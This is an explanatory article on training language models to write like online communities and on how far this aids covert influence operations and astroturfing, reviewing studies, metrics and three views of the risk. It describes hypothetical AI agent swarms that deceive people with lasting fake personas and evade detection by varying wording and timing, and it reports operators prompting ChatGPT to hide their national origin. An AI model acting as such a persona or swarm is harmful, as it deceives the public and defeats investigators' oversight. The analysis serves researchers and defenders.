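# Language Models That Write Like a Community and Their Use in Influence Operations

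## What influence operations are and why a community's voice matters to them

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or behaviour that hides who is behind it or what they want. Governments, companies, political groups and agencies working for paying clients all run them. Ben Nimmo, who investigates such campaigns, defines an influence operation in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) as any effort to influence public debate or decisions that relies partly or wholly on covert activity. He keeps the word "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of false information, which an influence operation may or may not involve.

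Much of this work uses personas, which are invented people with names, histories and opinions, in whose names accounts post. Some personas work alone. In one Iranian operation that Nimmo mentions, the operators posed as journalists and approached real people for interviews. Other personas work together in astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support or opposition by posing as many independent people. The word goes back to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas who received a flood of letters in 1985 against a plan to raise taxes on alcohol. He supposedly remarked that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) retells the story without vouching for it. It also shows that researchers disagree about what the word covers, with some limiting it to politics and others including fake product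 reviews. The essential parts are central coordination and participants who pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently, and both are in the definition that Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) use for political campaigns in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*.

Astroturfing doesn't need false statements, as an invented case shows. A town plans to close Mill Street to cars, and the firm that owns the car park there has one employee open forty accounts on the town's online forum. One account posts that the last roadworks overran by eleven weeks, which is true. Another links to the council's own estimate that the closure will add six minutes to a bus route. A third writes only "Vote no on Thursday." A fact-checker could find nothing to correct in the forty posts, and the employee may even agree with every word. But a neighbour who reads the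 thread will conclude that forty residents have each decided to oppose the plan. The deception is about who is speaking and how many of them there are. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) point out in *When Detection Fails* that methods for catching disinformation don't work here, because the opinion in each post may be defensible even though the crowd is fake.

Platforms have therefore written rules about accounts as well as content. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour generally means accounts working together while hiding their common control. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term more narrowly. Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy forbids networks of deceptive accounts under common control, whatever their content or ideology, but reserves the term for particularly sophisticated cases, where false identities are central and the operators actively try to evade detection or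 appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier condition that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The car-park employee would break the rule against deceptive networks. Whether the forty accounts also amount to coordinated inauthentic behaviour in Meta's sense would depend on how hard the employee tried to hide.

### How campaigns gave themselves away

In the past, operators who wrote for a foreign audience could reveal their first language through their writing. *TexTrolls* (2019) studied Russian accounts on Twitter, most of which posed as people living elsewhere and tweeted in English. People who learned English later in life tend to build sentences differently from native speakers, so the study used the frequency of small words such as "the", the sequence of parts of speech and the grammatical links between words as clues to the writer's first language.

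Copying was the other weakness. In early 2020 an Iranian operation misspelled "U.S. Navy" as "U.S. navay", and researchers could trace the text everywhere someone had pasted it without proofreading. Schoch and colleagues explain that such copying recurs because the people posting are usually hired. Their employer wants original, convincing contributions but can't easily check how much effort each worker puts in, so workers save effort by posting the same text from several accounts. By looking for accounts that posted or reposted identical messages within a short time of each other, Schoch and colleagues caught on average 74% of the accounts in each campaign they tested. Twitter itself had exposed nearly all of these campaigns.

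A language model eases both problems. It writes fluent English for operators who cannot, and it lets them produce a fortieth variation on a theme with no more effort than the first. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* examined five operations that had used the company's services and found that all five had produced more text, with fewer language errors, than their human operators could have managed alone. Two years later, the operators of a Russia-linked campaign told OpenAI's ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Brandt observes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026) that their posts in several languages lacked the mistakes that used to expose such efforts.

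An operator can now buy correct English for very little, but sounding like a member of a community takes more than sounding like a native speaker.

### What members notice about a newcomer

Online communities develop their own ways of writing, and newcomers take a long time to pick them up. In *Language use as a reflection of socialization in online communities*, Nguyen and Rosé (2011) measured this process on a large breast cancer forum. They studied 3,012 members who had stayed for at least two years, and compared the words members used in each week of their first year after registering with the words they used in their second year. The difference shrank steadily, and the members' language settled after eight or nine months. One woman wrote "my husband" in her first days on the forum. Years later she wrote "DH", for "dear husband", and addressed other members by name about their particular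 troubles.

An outsider could learn "DH" quickly, since the forum explains its abbreviations to new users, but learning whom to tease and whom to comfort takes longer. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of research on language and social groups, reports that members of other forums adapt to the community's language at first, then at some point stop, while the community keeps changing. Long-time members can therefore sound dated, so not every real member uses the latest slang.

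Language matters even more where people post anonymously. When Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues studied /b/, a board of the website 4chan, in *4chan and /b/* (2011), more than 90% of its posts were anonymous, so readers had almost nothing but the post itself to judge a poster by. Writing in the board's dialect was the basic sign of membership, and regulars told anyone who got it wrong to "LURK MOAR", meaning to read for longer before posting. Regulars also challenged newcomers to post a small pyramid of three triangles, which they could not do by copying an earlier one. The copy lined up correctly while the newcomer was typing but came out crooked once posted, because the correct version needed a particular series of character codes. Bernstein and colleagues treat this as a signal that only someone with the right knowledge can give. Such signals are useful to members as long as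 outsiders find them hard to fake, and a language model might make them easier to fake.

Opinions also identify members of a community. Regulars on a cycling forum will react predictably to a proposed helmet law, and a poster who uses the right slang but misjudges that reaction will still seem odd. *Handle with CARE* (2026) tests whether language models can reproduce such reactions. The model receives the name and self-description of a subreddit (a topical forum on Reddit), along with an article's headline and opening, and has to write the comment that a member would plausibly have left.

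### How a language model takes on a voice

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. During training, it processes an enormous amount of writing and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. It writes by making one prediction after another. Its default style tends to be fairly generic, and people can change it in three main ways.

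Prompting means describing the desired result in ordinary words, for instance by asking for a comment in the manner of a keen cyclist. The prompt can also include sample posts, called in-context examples, for the model to imitate. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the effect lasts only while the instructions and samples remain in the prompt. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. This changes the weights, so the model keeps the new style without needing samples in the prompt.

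Community-style alignment means adapting a language model, by any of these methods, so that its output matches the vocabulary, tone and opinions of a particular community. ("Alignment" here means fit with a group, not safety or good behavior.) The definition follows Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, who wanted a model to capture a community's collective mindset as well as its voice. For public health purposes, they built models of Twitter communities concerned with dieting and body image to find out which of them held beliefs associated with eating disorders. For each community, they compared a model fine-tuned on up to 10,000 of its tweets with a model given 250 tweets in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model matched the community more closely.

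### A platform, a community or a person

Studies of imitation differ in what they ask a model to imitate, and a result for one target needn't hold for another.

The broadest target is a platform's general style. Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned models on tweets about random topics, so the models learned how people write on Twitter rather than how any group there thinks. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o used far more emojis than people do, a difference of 0.92 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible). Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 0.05, but hashtag use went from too high to too low.

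A community's voice is a narrower target and includes mood and opinion. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote comments for a science forum from prompts alone. Its comments were angrier and less joyous than those of the users it imitated, and any excess formality could reveal to other members that a machine wrote them.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could imitate one person's voice, using five writing samples from each of some 400 ordinary people. The models could approximate a person's style in news articles and emails, but did much worse with blogs and forum posts, where style is looser. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, and readers judged its imitation more faithful to the author's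 style than one by a trained human writer. Among readers who had trained as writers, the estimated chance of favoring the model's imitation was about three in four. Most forum members, however, have not written books that a model could be fine-tuned on.

For astroturfing, the community's voice is probably the most important one to imitate. Forty accounts that all wrote like the same person would not pass as forty people. Forty that wrote like typical Twitter users would pass on Twitter but might stand out on the breast cancer forum. Imitating one person is more useful for impersonating a known member or keeping a persona consistent over months.

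### The Breakout Scale

Whether any of this helps an operation depends on what counts as success, and investigators rarely know what the operators wanted. Nimmo's Breakout Scale therefore measures how far content spreads beyond the place where the operators first plant it. Content has to reach a community before it can change any minds there, and outsiders can observe how it travels. A "breakout" happens when people outside the operation carry the material to a new audience.

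| Category | How far the material has spread | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign of 2017 accused protesters of astroturfing, produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without breaking out on any | The pro-Chinese network "Spamouflage Dragon" had hundreds of accounts on three platforms, and only its own accounts reacted |
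| Three | It breaks out in several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" and "QAnon" conspiracy theories, before the press covered them |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | Reuters briefly carried a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian website |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters repeated a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
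| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or contains a call for violence | Russian hackers' leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 led the party's chair to resign |

A category describes an operation at one moment, so an operation can move up the scale and back down. A high category doesn't prove impact. In 2016, Russian operators organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people on one side to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people joined that side, about 60 joined the other, and nobody was hurt.

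Nimmo's scale can also underrate an operation, and that error matters more for this subject. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) points out that the scale suits operations meant to go viral and can miss those that work by building relationships inside a community. A persona that spent a year earning the trust of one forum would stay in Category One, however much it swayed the people there. Researchers have other measures, and EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several of them, but companies and investigators often report in Nimmo's categories.

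By that measure, the early AI-assisted campaigns did badly. None of the five that OpenAI described in 2024 rose above Category Two. The Russia-linked campaign of 2026 reached the low end of Category Three, though Brandt still calls its reach modest. There are two different explanations for the poor results in 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that some of the little genuine engagement came from users who called the posts out as fake, and quoted Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, on the old problem of "how to get people to fall for it". That sounds like a failure of voice, which a model trained on the community's own posts might fix. But Nimmo also said, in Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024), that the hardest part was getting material to spread into the mainstream, and sounding like an insider doesn't help if nobody sees the post. It is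 unclear whether a convincing insider voice would remove an obstacle that was actually holding propagandists back.

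## How a model is trained to write like a community

Most researchers who train models to write like a community want to study that community. They may want to ask the model survey questions that thousands of members would never take the time to answer, or use it to guess how members would react to a piece of news. Their published methods differ in detail but follow the same sequence. The researchers choose a community, collect its posts, turn the posts into training examples, and fine-tune the model on them. Then they compare what the model writes with what members wrote.

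### From a community to a set of examples

Reddit makes the first step easy because each subreddit is already a named community. Twitter has no such divisions, so researchers have to group users by what they do. *CommunityLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) sorted about 255,000 American users into Republicans and Democrats according to which politicians they followed. Chu and colleagues gathered 2.6 million tweets about dieting, weight and eating disorders from 557,000 users, and linked users who reposted each other. They then used a clustering program to find groups of users with many links to each other and few to anyone else. After examining what these groups discussed, they sorted them into six communities, which ranged from people who promote eating disorders to people who campaign against them.

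How researchers define the community affects what the model learns. A subreddit includes everyone who posts there, even people who come to argue, while a cluster of people who repost one another probably leaves out most of those arguments.

A model fine-tuned on raw posts learns to continue text, such as a half-written tweet, but can't do much else. Researchers therefore arrange the posts in pairs of an instruction and a response. Chu and colleagues used a general request for a tweet as the instruction and a real tweet from the community, copied word for word, as the response. After training on thousands of these pairs, the model answers a request for a tweet with something that resembles the community's own. Chu and colleagues also mixed in ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects so that the model could still do other tasks, such as filling in a questionnaire.

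Chu and colleagues removed hashtags, emojis, links and the names of other users from their training tweets, and discarded replies. When they had more tweets than they needed, they kept the ones that another language model found most predictable. This filtering makes the examples cleaner, but it also removes the names and replies that show who knows whom.

### Two early attempts

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 4.7 million Republican tweets and another on 4.7 million Democratic tweets. When the two models completed a sentence about Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became the face of the US response to COVID-19, the Democratic model's most likely word was "hero" and the Republican model's was "liar".

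For a fuller test, Jiang and colleagues used 30 people and groups that 3,080 Americans had rated in a national survey in April 2020. Each party's model wrote 1,000 remarks about each of them, and a separate program scored the remarks as positive, neutral or negative. In 97% of cases, averaged over five runs, the party whose model wrote more warmly about a person or group had also rated them higher in the survey.

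That figure is not very impressive, because methods without fine-tuning scored nearly as high. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30, so always answering "Democrats" would have scored 70%. Averaging the sentiment of the real tweets that mentioned each person's surname or each group scored 93%. GPT-3, a larger model, also scored 93% without fine-tuning when prompted to speak for a given party. With 30 items, the gap between 93% and 97% is about one item. The fine-tuned models also copied heavily from their training tweets, which already contained 65% of the Republican model's test remarks and 70% of the Democratic model's. A propagandist would gain little from such a model, because investigators could find the originals, much as they traced the misspelled "U.S. navay".

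*Community-Cross-Instruct* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write the training pairs. GPT-4o read batches of comments on one topic from several subreddits and produced questions on which the subreddits would differ, with an answer for each subreddit. One question was how the government should tax legal marijuana. The r/Liberal answer was that the taxes should pay for public services and health, and the r/Anarcho_Capitalism answer was that there should be little or no tax, to prevent black markets. The researchers did this for five political subreddits and three about diet, and fine-tuned a separate model on each subreddit's answers.

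The researchers used four-option multiple-choice questions to test whether the models had absorbed the communities' opinions. On the political subreddits, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta, chose the community's answer 60% of the time. Without fine-tuning but with 300 relevant comments in its prompt, the same model scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often produced text unrelated to the question. But the unmodified model scored 62% when the prompt only named the subreddit. On the diet subreddits, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the unmodified model given the subreddit's name, 69% to 66%.

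Llama's original training data presumably included these subreddits. Some communities, such as a cluster of people who repost one another, have no name to give the model, so fine-tuning is probably more useful for them.

The scores may also be too high because GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test, which He and colleagues acknowledge could favor the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o also wrote the answers in its own style, so a model trained on them learns what r/Liberal thinks about marijuana taxes but not how its members write. He and colleagues say that by "alignment" they mean only views and opinions. An influence operation would need to imitate the community's style as well. Chu and colleagues tried to capture both by using real tweets as the responses.

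### Six dieting communities on Twitter

Chu and colleagues used each fine-tuned model to write tweets on the same 27 topics and discarded any that closely resembled a real tweet, which removed the copying that had affected *CommunityLM*. They compared the remaining tweets with those from the model that had only sample tweets in its prompt.

For their first test, they trained a classifier on real tweets to identify which of the six communities a tweet came from. It was right 74% of the time on real tweets it had not seen before, compared with about 17% for random guessing. For machine-written tweets, they reported an F1 score, which combines the share of tweets assigned to a community that belonged there with the share of that community's tweets that the classifier found. The score was 0.53 for the fine-tuned models and 0.40 for the model with examples in its prompt.

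The fine-tuned tweets had more of their community's distinguishing features than the prompted tweets, but fewer than the real tweets. The size of the gap between fine-tuned and real tweets is uncertain, because accuracy and F1 are different measures and because topic made the real tweets easier to classify. A community that mostly discusses weight-loss drugs, for example, can be identified by its subject. The machine-written tweets covered the same topics for every community, so the classifier had to rely more on attitude and wording.

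The second test measured distance in meaning. A language model converts each tweet into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that tweets with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is a point in space, a collection of tweets is a cloud of points. The Fréchet distance treats each cloud as bell-shaped, so that its centre *m* and its spread *S* describe it completely, and then compares the two clouds:

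d² = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

The first term grows as the centres move apart, and the second grows as the spreads become less alike. "Tr" is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two clouds have the same centre and spread, the distance is zero.

| Community | Distance from real tweets, examples in the prompt | Distance from real tweets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting eating disorders | 1.16 | 0.82 |
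| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Against eating disorders | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Fine-tuning brought the generated tweets closer to the real ones in five communities but took them much further away in the sixth, the weight-loss drugs community. A shortage of data doesn't explain the failure, because that model had the full 10,000 tweets to learn from, while the model for the campaigners against eating disorders had 2,900 and came closest of all. Chu and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance with software from *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (Kour, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022). That paper points out that the distance increases both when one collection of texts contains a kind of post that the other lacks and when it lacks a kind that the other contains, so the distance alone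 can't show which happened here.

Chu and colleagues also had a human annotator, who knew how people discuss eating disorders on social media, compare 300 pairs of tweets, 50 for each community. Each pair had one tweet from the fine-tuned model and one from the prompted model, on the same topic. The annotator considered in-group language, typical themes, capitalisation and coherence, and chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match in 248 pairs (83%).

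This is the study's most striking result, but it rests on one person's judgement, and no second expert checked it. Elsewhere in the study, two experts labelled the same set of tweets as harmful or not, and they agreed only moderately. The annotator also never compared a machine-written tweet with a real one. The result shows that fine-tuning beat prompting, but not whether members of these communities would have believed that a fellow member wrote the tweets.

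The fine-tuned models again came closer to most of the communities on emotion and toxicity, which were scored by software. The two experts reviewed 360 real and machine-written tweets for harm, but agreed on a category of harm for only 41. That is too few to provide much support for the claim that the models reproduced each community's mix of harmful content.

Chu and colleagues then gave the models a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen people for eating disorders. On its scale of concern about weight and shape, the model of the community promoting eating disorders scored 45, the keto model 33 and the model of the campaigners against eating disorders 13. The researchers took the keto score as a warning that the keto community might lead people towards an eating disorder. The ranking fits what they had seen in the posts, but no community members filled in the questionnaire, so the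 researchers could not compare the models' scores with members' own.

### Recognisable or natural

The classifier test rewards a model for writing text that is recognisable as its community's. A model could do well on it by exaggerating the community's writing habits, so researchers also need to measure whether the text looks like something people would write. A 2026 project found that making text recognisable and making it realistic are conflicting goals.

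*RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026) collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about well-being in cities. It then grouped the users into communities in five ways: by subreddit, by which subreddits they had in common, by the content of what they wrote, by a blend of the last two, and by who replied to whom. It trained one adapter for each grouping. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Each adapter learned to write as any of the ten largest communities, whichever the prompt named.

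Ghaffari and colleagues measured how recognisable the communities were by training a simple classifier on the machine-written comments and testing whether it could tell which community each comment was supposed to come from. Guessing among the ten communities would give an F1 score of about 0.1. They measured naturalness with MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) developed to compare machine text with human text.

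MAUVE accounts for two kinds of error. Suppose members of a cycling forum post route advice, complaints about drivers, and jokes. A model makes the first error if it also posts cheerful paragraphs about the health benefits of cycling, which members don't write. A model that posts excellent route advice but never jokes makes the second error, because it leaves out part of what members write, even though none of its posts would look wrong individually.

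To calculate the score, a program turns every text into an embedding, sorts the embeddings into groups of similar texts, and counts what share of the human texts (P) and what share of the machine texts (Q) falls into each group. Pillutla and colleagues compare P and Q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of shares predicts another. Because the divergence becomes infinite if one side has a kind of text that the other lacks completely, such as the missing jokes, they compare each set with a mixture of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The divergence of Q from R measures the first error, and the divergence of P from R measures the second. Varying λ traces out a curve of the two errors, rescaled so that smaller errors give larger values, and the MAUVE score is the area under that curve. The score runs from just above 0 to 1, and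 reaches 1 only if P and Q are identical.

| How the researchers defined a community | Recognisable as its community (F1) | Natural (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Subreddits in common | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Blend of subreddits and content | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Who replies to whom | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| Content of what people write | 0.132 | 0.205 |
| No division, everyone pooled | – | 0.239 |
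| Original model, no adapter | – | 0.025 |

The two columns rank the five adapters in exactly opposite orders. The subreddit adapter was the most recognisable and the least natural, though still more natural than the original model. An adapter trained on everyone together, without dividing them into communities, had the highest MAUVE score. That comparison is rough because Ghaffari and colleagues calculated its score from a tenth as many comments as the other adapters' scores.

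Exaggeration may be part of the explanation. The subreddit adapter also had the least varied vocabulary of the five, which would fit a model that overuses a few typical words. And because the classifier was trained only on machine-written comments, its score shows that the model's communities differed from one another but not that they resembled the real ones. Chu and colleagues' classifier was a better test of resemblance because it was trained on real tweets.

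Five adapters on one small model are too few to establish a general rule. The subreddit adapter also did best on some other measures, such as how closely the mood of its comments matched that of real ones. But Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, found a related trade-off: adjustments that made replies harder for software to tell from human ones also moved them further in meaning from the real person's reply.

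Anyone who claims that a model's posts are indistinguishable from a community's therefore needs to report both kinds of score, since a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. The difference also matters for astroturfing, because missing variety shows up only across many posts. A neighbour who reads one comment about Mill Street can't notice it, but someone who collects all forty might.

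### Right on average, wrong in the thread

A post on a forum usually responds to something, so a model needs to predict how the community would react to a particular remark or event. Models are worse at this than at resembling the community in general. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) gave 17 models a subreddit's profile, a post, and usually about four comments, and tested whether they could pick the comment that the community had preferred, judging by its votes. Across 6,919 subreddits, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, against about 25% for guessing. Recognising a community seems to be easier than predicting what it will like. When given a pattern of votes and asked to pick the community behind it from a list, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time.

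Accuracy also fell for subreddits with few subscribers. Lin and Wei link this to how much data about a community is available. An outsider would most need help imitating the voice of a small forum with its own customs, but a model is likely to have the least data about such a forum. However, these models had not been fine-tuned on the communities, and all are older than the best models now available.

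*Handle with CARE* separates the average reaction from the individual one more directly. It covers 207 subreddits and 9,947 of their most upvoted comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 from 2020. Two successive versions of Google's Gemini wrote comments on the same articles, first with no information about the community, then with the subreddit's name, and finally with its name, its self-description and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 labelled the attitude and tone of the real and simulated comments.

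With the community's name, the models became much better at reproducing which subreddits were generally more positive or negative than others, but barely better at predicting the reaction to a given article. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the real attitude 63% of the time without knowing the community and 62% of the time with its name. Sarcasm showed a similar pattern. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's when it knew nothing about the community. With the full description and the reasoning step, its share fell to 22%. But the sarcasm was in the wrong places, and the proportion of its comments whose tone matched a real reaction to the same article dropped from 36% to 31%.

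The extra information also made Gemini 2.5 Pro's tone more accurate in 71 subreddits and less accurate in 103. For the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, tone improved in 88 subreddits and worsened in 88. The researchers did not try to explain which kinds of community saw improvement, so someone who wanted to imitate a particular subreddit couldn't tell in advance whether describing it to the model would help.

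Members also disagree with one another, which makes the mismatch less damning. The most upvoted real comment predicted the community's attitude correctly only 68% of the time. A simulated comment that misses the typical reaction may still be one a member could have written, and a covert account only needs to be plausible. *Handle with CARE* tested only prompting, so it can't show whether fine-tuning on a community's own comments would have improved the timing.

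Evidence on fine-tuning models to produce particular replies comes from work on individuals. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested three small open-weight models on a task they call conditioned comment prediction, in which the model is given one user's replies to earlier posts and has to predict that user's reply to a new one. They used English and German tweets and comments from a Luxembourgish news site, with 650 test users in each language.

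Fine-tuning reliably improved the form of the replies, but its effect on their content depended on the language. In English, the replies came closer in meaning to what the users had written. In German, this similarity hardly changed, and in Luxembourgish it fell, even though the length of the replies became much more realistic. Schwager and colleagues suggest that the models did not know Luxembourgish well enough and learned the form of a comment without its meaning. They used small models, and larger ones might not have this problem. Realistic form can also hide the wrong content in English. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user replied with a laugh and "Story of my life." The fine-tuned model's reply, "You should be grateful you have a job," had the length and casual tone of a tweet but took the opposite side.

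Once the model had been fine-tuned, information about the user made little difference. On a scale of distance in meaning from 0 to 2, Llama's English replies were 0.418 from the real ones when it was given no information about the user, and 0.397 when it was given both a biography and the user's past replies. Most of the benefit came from learning how people on Twitter reply in general. Past replies also helped more than a biography. Without fine-tuning, a model given only a biography wrote replies almost five times as long as the real ones, while one given only past replies got the length nearly right.

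### Intended uses and the researchers' own warnings

Jiang and colleagues hoped that Republicans and Democrats would use their models to learn how the other side sees the world, while He and colleagues wanted a cheap way to survey groups that pollsters struggle to reach, and to spot harmful health advice early. Chu and colleagues had both public health and moderation in mind, since communities that promote eating disorders often use coded language that moderators don't recognise. Lin and Wei were concerned that models trained to suit everyone end up ignoring the norms of smaller groups.

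Researchers' warnings about these models have moved closer to influence operations over time. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues worried mainly that consulting a model instead of a community would erase individual voices, and said the model was a starting point and no substitute for talking to people. In 2024, He and colleagues advised keeping such models in controlled research settings. Chu and colleagues acknowledged that malicious users could use their method to "extract, amplify, and regenerate harmful information", and said they would share their code only with researchers who had a legitimate purpose.

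By 2026, Schwager and colleagues had named coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a danger of their own work. They note that older bot campaigns filled in templates, whereas a model can give each account a different reply that suits the conversation, and that after fine-tuning, small models do this about as well as larger ones. The posts needed to train such a model are already public. Schwager and colleagues used posts from thousands of ordinary users and acknowledge that none of them had given informed consent to a machine imitating them.

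## Three views of the danger

A language model can now imitate a community's posts passably well, but researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some expect fake crowds larger and more convincing than any human staff could run. Others reply that the work of writing never held propagandists back. Still others worry that platforms, governments and ordinary readers will mistreat real people because they fear fake ones. Some people accept parts of all three arguments.

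### Crowds that need no staff

Two months after the release of ChatGPT, researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of social media, published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023). According to *Cheap Tricks*, a report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for the investigations company Graphika, the paper forecast that more groups would run influence operations and that more would hire outside firms to run them. Campaigns would become larger and more efficient and would try new tactics, and their content would become more persuasive and harder to discover.

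The 2023 researchers also asked whether propagandists would do better with general-purpose models or with models adapted to persuasion. They suggested that someone might adapt a smaller, less capable model. Several community models built since then are small models adapted in much this way, though for research.

Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Josh Goldstein of Georgetown were among those who warned of the danger early. In the McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, DiResta recalls that older fake accounts often misused slang, copied material or felt inauthentic in some other way. A model can write for a particular community and keep up a conversation when someone replies.

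Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, develop the argument furthest. They begin with a campaign that seems to have achieved little, in which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and a later study detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, so Schroeder and colleagues don't call the campaign a complete failure. They treat it as an example of the limits on any campaign run by people, who cost money, can post only so fast and learn slowly from what fails.

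Their next premise is that AI agents, meaning models that use tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps, can lift those limits. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

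The car-park employee with forty accounts has to remember which persona has a child at the local school and which one takes the bus. Agents could track such details for thousands of personas for years. They could detect that residents respond more to the bus delay than to the roadworks, and shift their posts toward the delay. In a parents' group, they could bring up the danger of diverted traffic near the school.

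Imitating a community lets a swarm's agents fit an appeal to the beliefs and cultural cues of each group they enter. It also helps them avoid detection, because investigators have usually looked for accounts that behave too much alike, as Schoch and colleagues did when they searched for identical messages. Accounts that use the right slang, vary their wording and post at irregular times don't leave that pattern.

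The argument also relies on Schroeder and colleagues' claim that people update their opinions based more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. If the same view appears in several communities that normally disagree, it looks like a broad consensus, and agents can strengthen that impression by liking one another's posts.

A false consensus could also make a whole group's judgement worse. Averaging many people's estimates often gives a better answer than asking an expert, but only if people make their mistakes independently. Standard statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* residents each estimate the delay that closing Mill Street would cause, with no general tendency to guess too high or too low, and each person's error has variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average has an error variance of σ²/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows. If residents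 influence one another, so that any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

and never falls below ρσ², however many people take part. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred residents are about as accurate as nine independent ones. Fake accounts can therefore do damage twice. Readers count them as extra people, and real residents who adjust their views to the fake ones begin to share the same errors. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that people on social media already influence one another heavily, so a swarm would worsen an existing problem.

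Members of the breast cancer forum took eight or nine months to settle into its language. Most hired staff could not spend that long on one forum, but an agent in a swarm could, and it could then stay. Schroeder and colleagues think a lasting presence could gradually change a community's language, symbols and sense of identity. They also expect swarms to harass politicians, journalists and dissidents with abuse that looks spontaneous, and to fill the web with text meant for the training data of future language models.

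They say the severity of these harms depends on whether platforms reward coordinated posting, and that people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities or relying on verified news outlets. The studies of community models don't provide enough support for the premise of "human-level mimicry." The models in *Handle with CARE* often wrongly predicted how a subreddit would react to a given article. That result doesn't refute the premise, because a swarm could learn from the replies it received.

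### Text that nobody reads

The 2016 figures can also be read another way. If 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Russian material, most users had little chance to be fooled by it, and better writing alone would not have changed that.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued early that the bottleneck is reaching people with misinformation, not creating it. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, broke the fear of an AI-driven flood of falsehoods into its premises, which are that AI helps people who spread falsehoods more than it helps honest writers, that the falsehoods reach an audience and hold its attention, and that they persuade it. Simon and Altay grant that the first premise might be true, but think the argument usually fails at the second, because people have limited attention and already see more political messages during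 an election than they can take in.

Simon, Altay and Mercier add that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. Extra supply would matter only if supply was short or people were looking for falsehoods they couldn't find. They think neither is likely, because the internet already holds plenty of false material that almost nobody reads, and those who do read it tend to seek it out. They also estimate that, because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance in favor of misinformation.

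Trust is scarce too. Simon and Altay argue that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a high-quality video shared by an ordinary user, because people rely on the BBC to check what it shares. AI can improve the user's video, but it can hardly make viewers trust the user. Persuasion is difficult even when a message reaches people. In one experiment they cite, some 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

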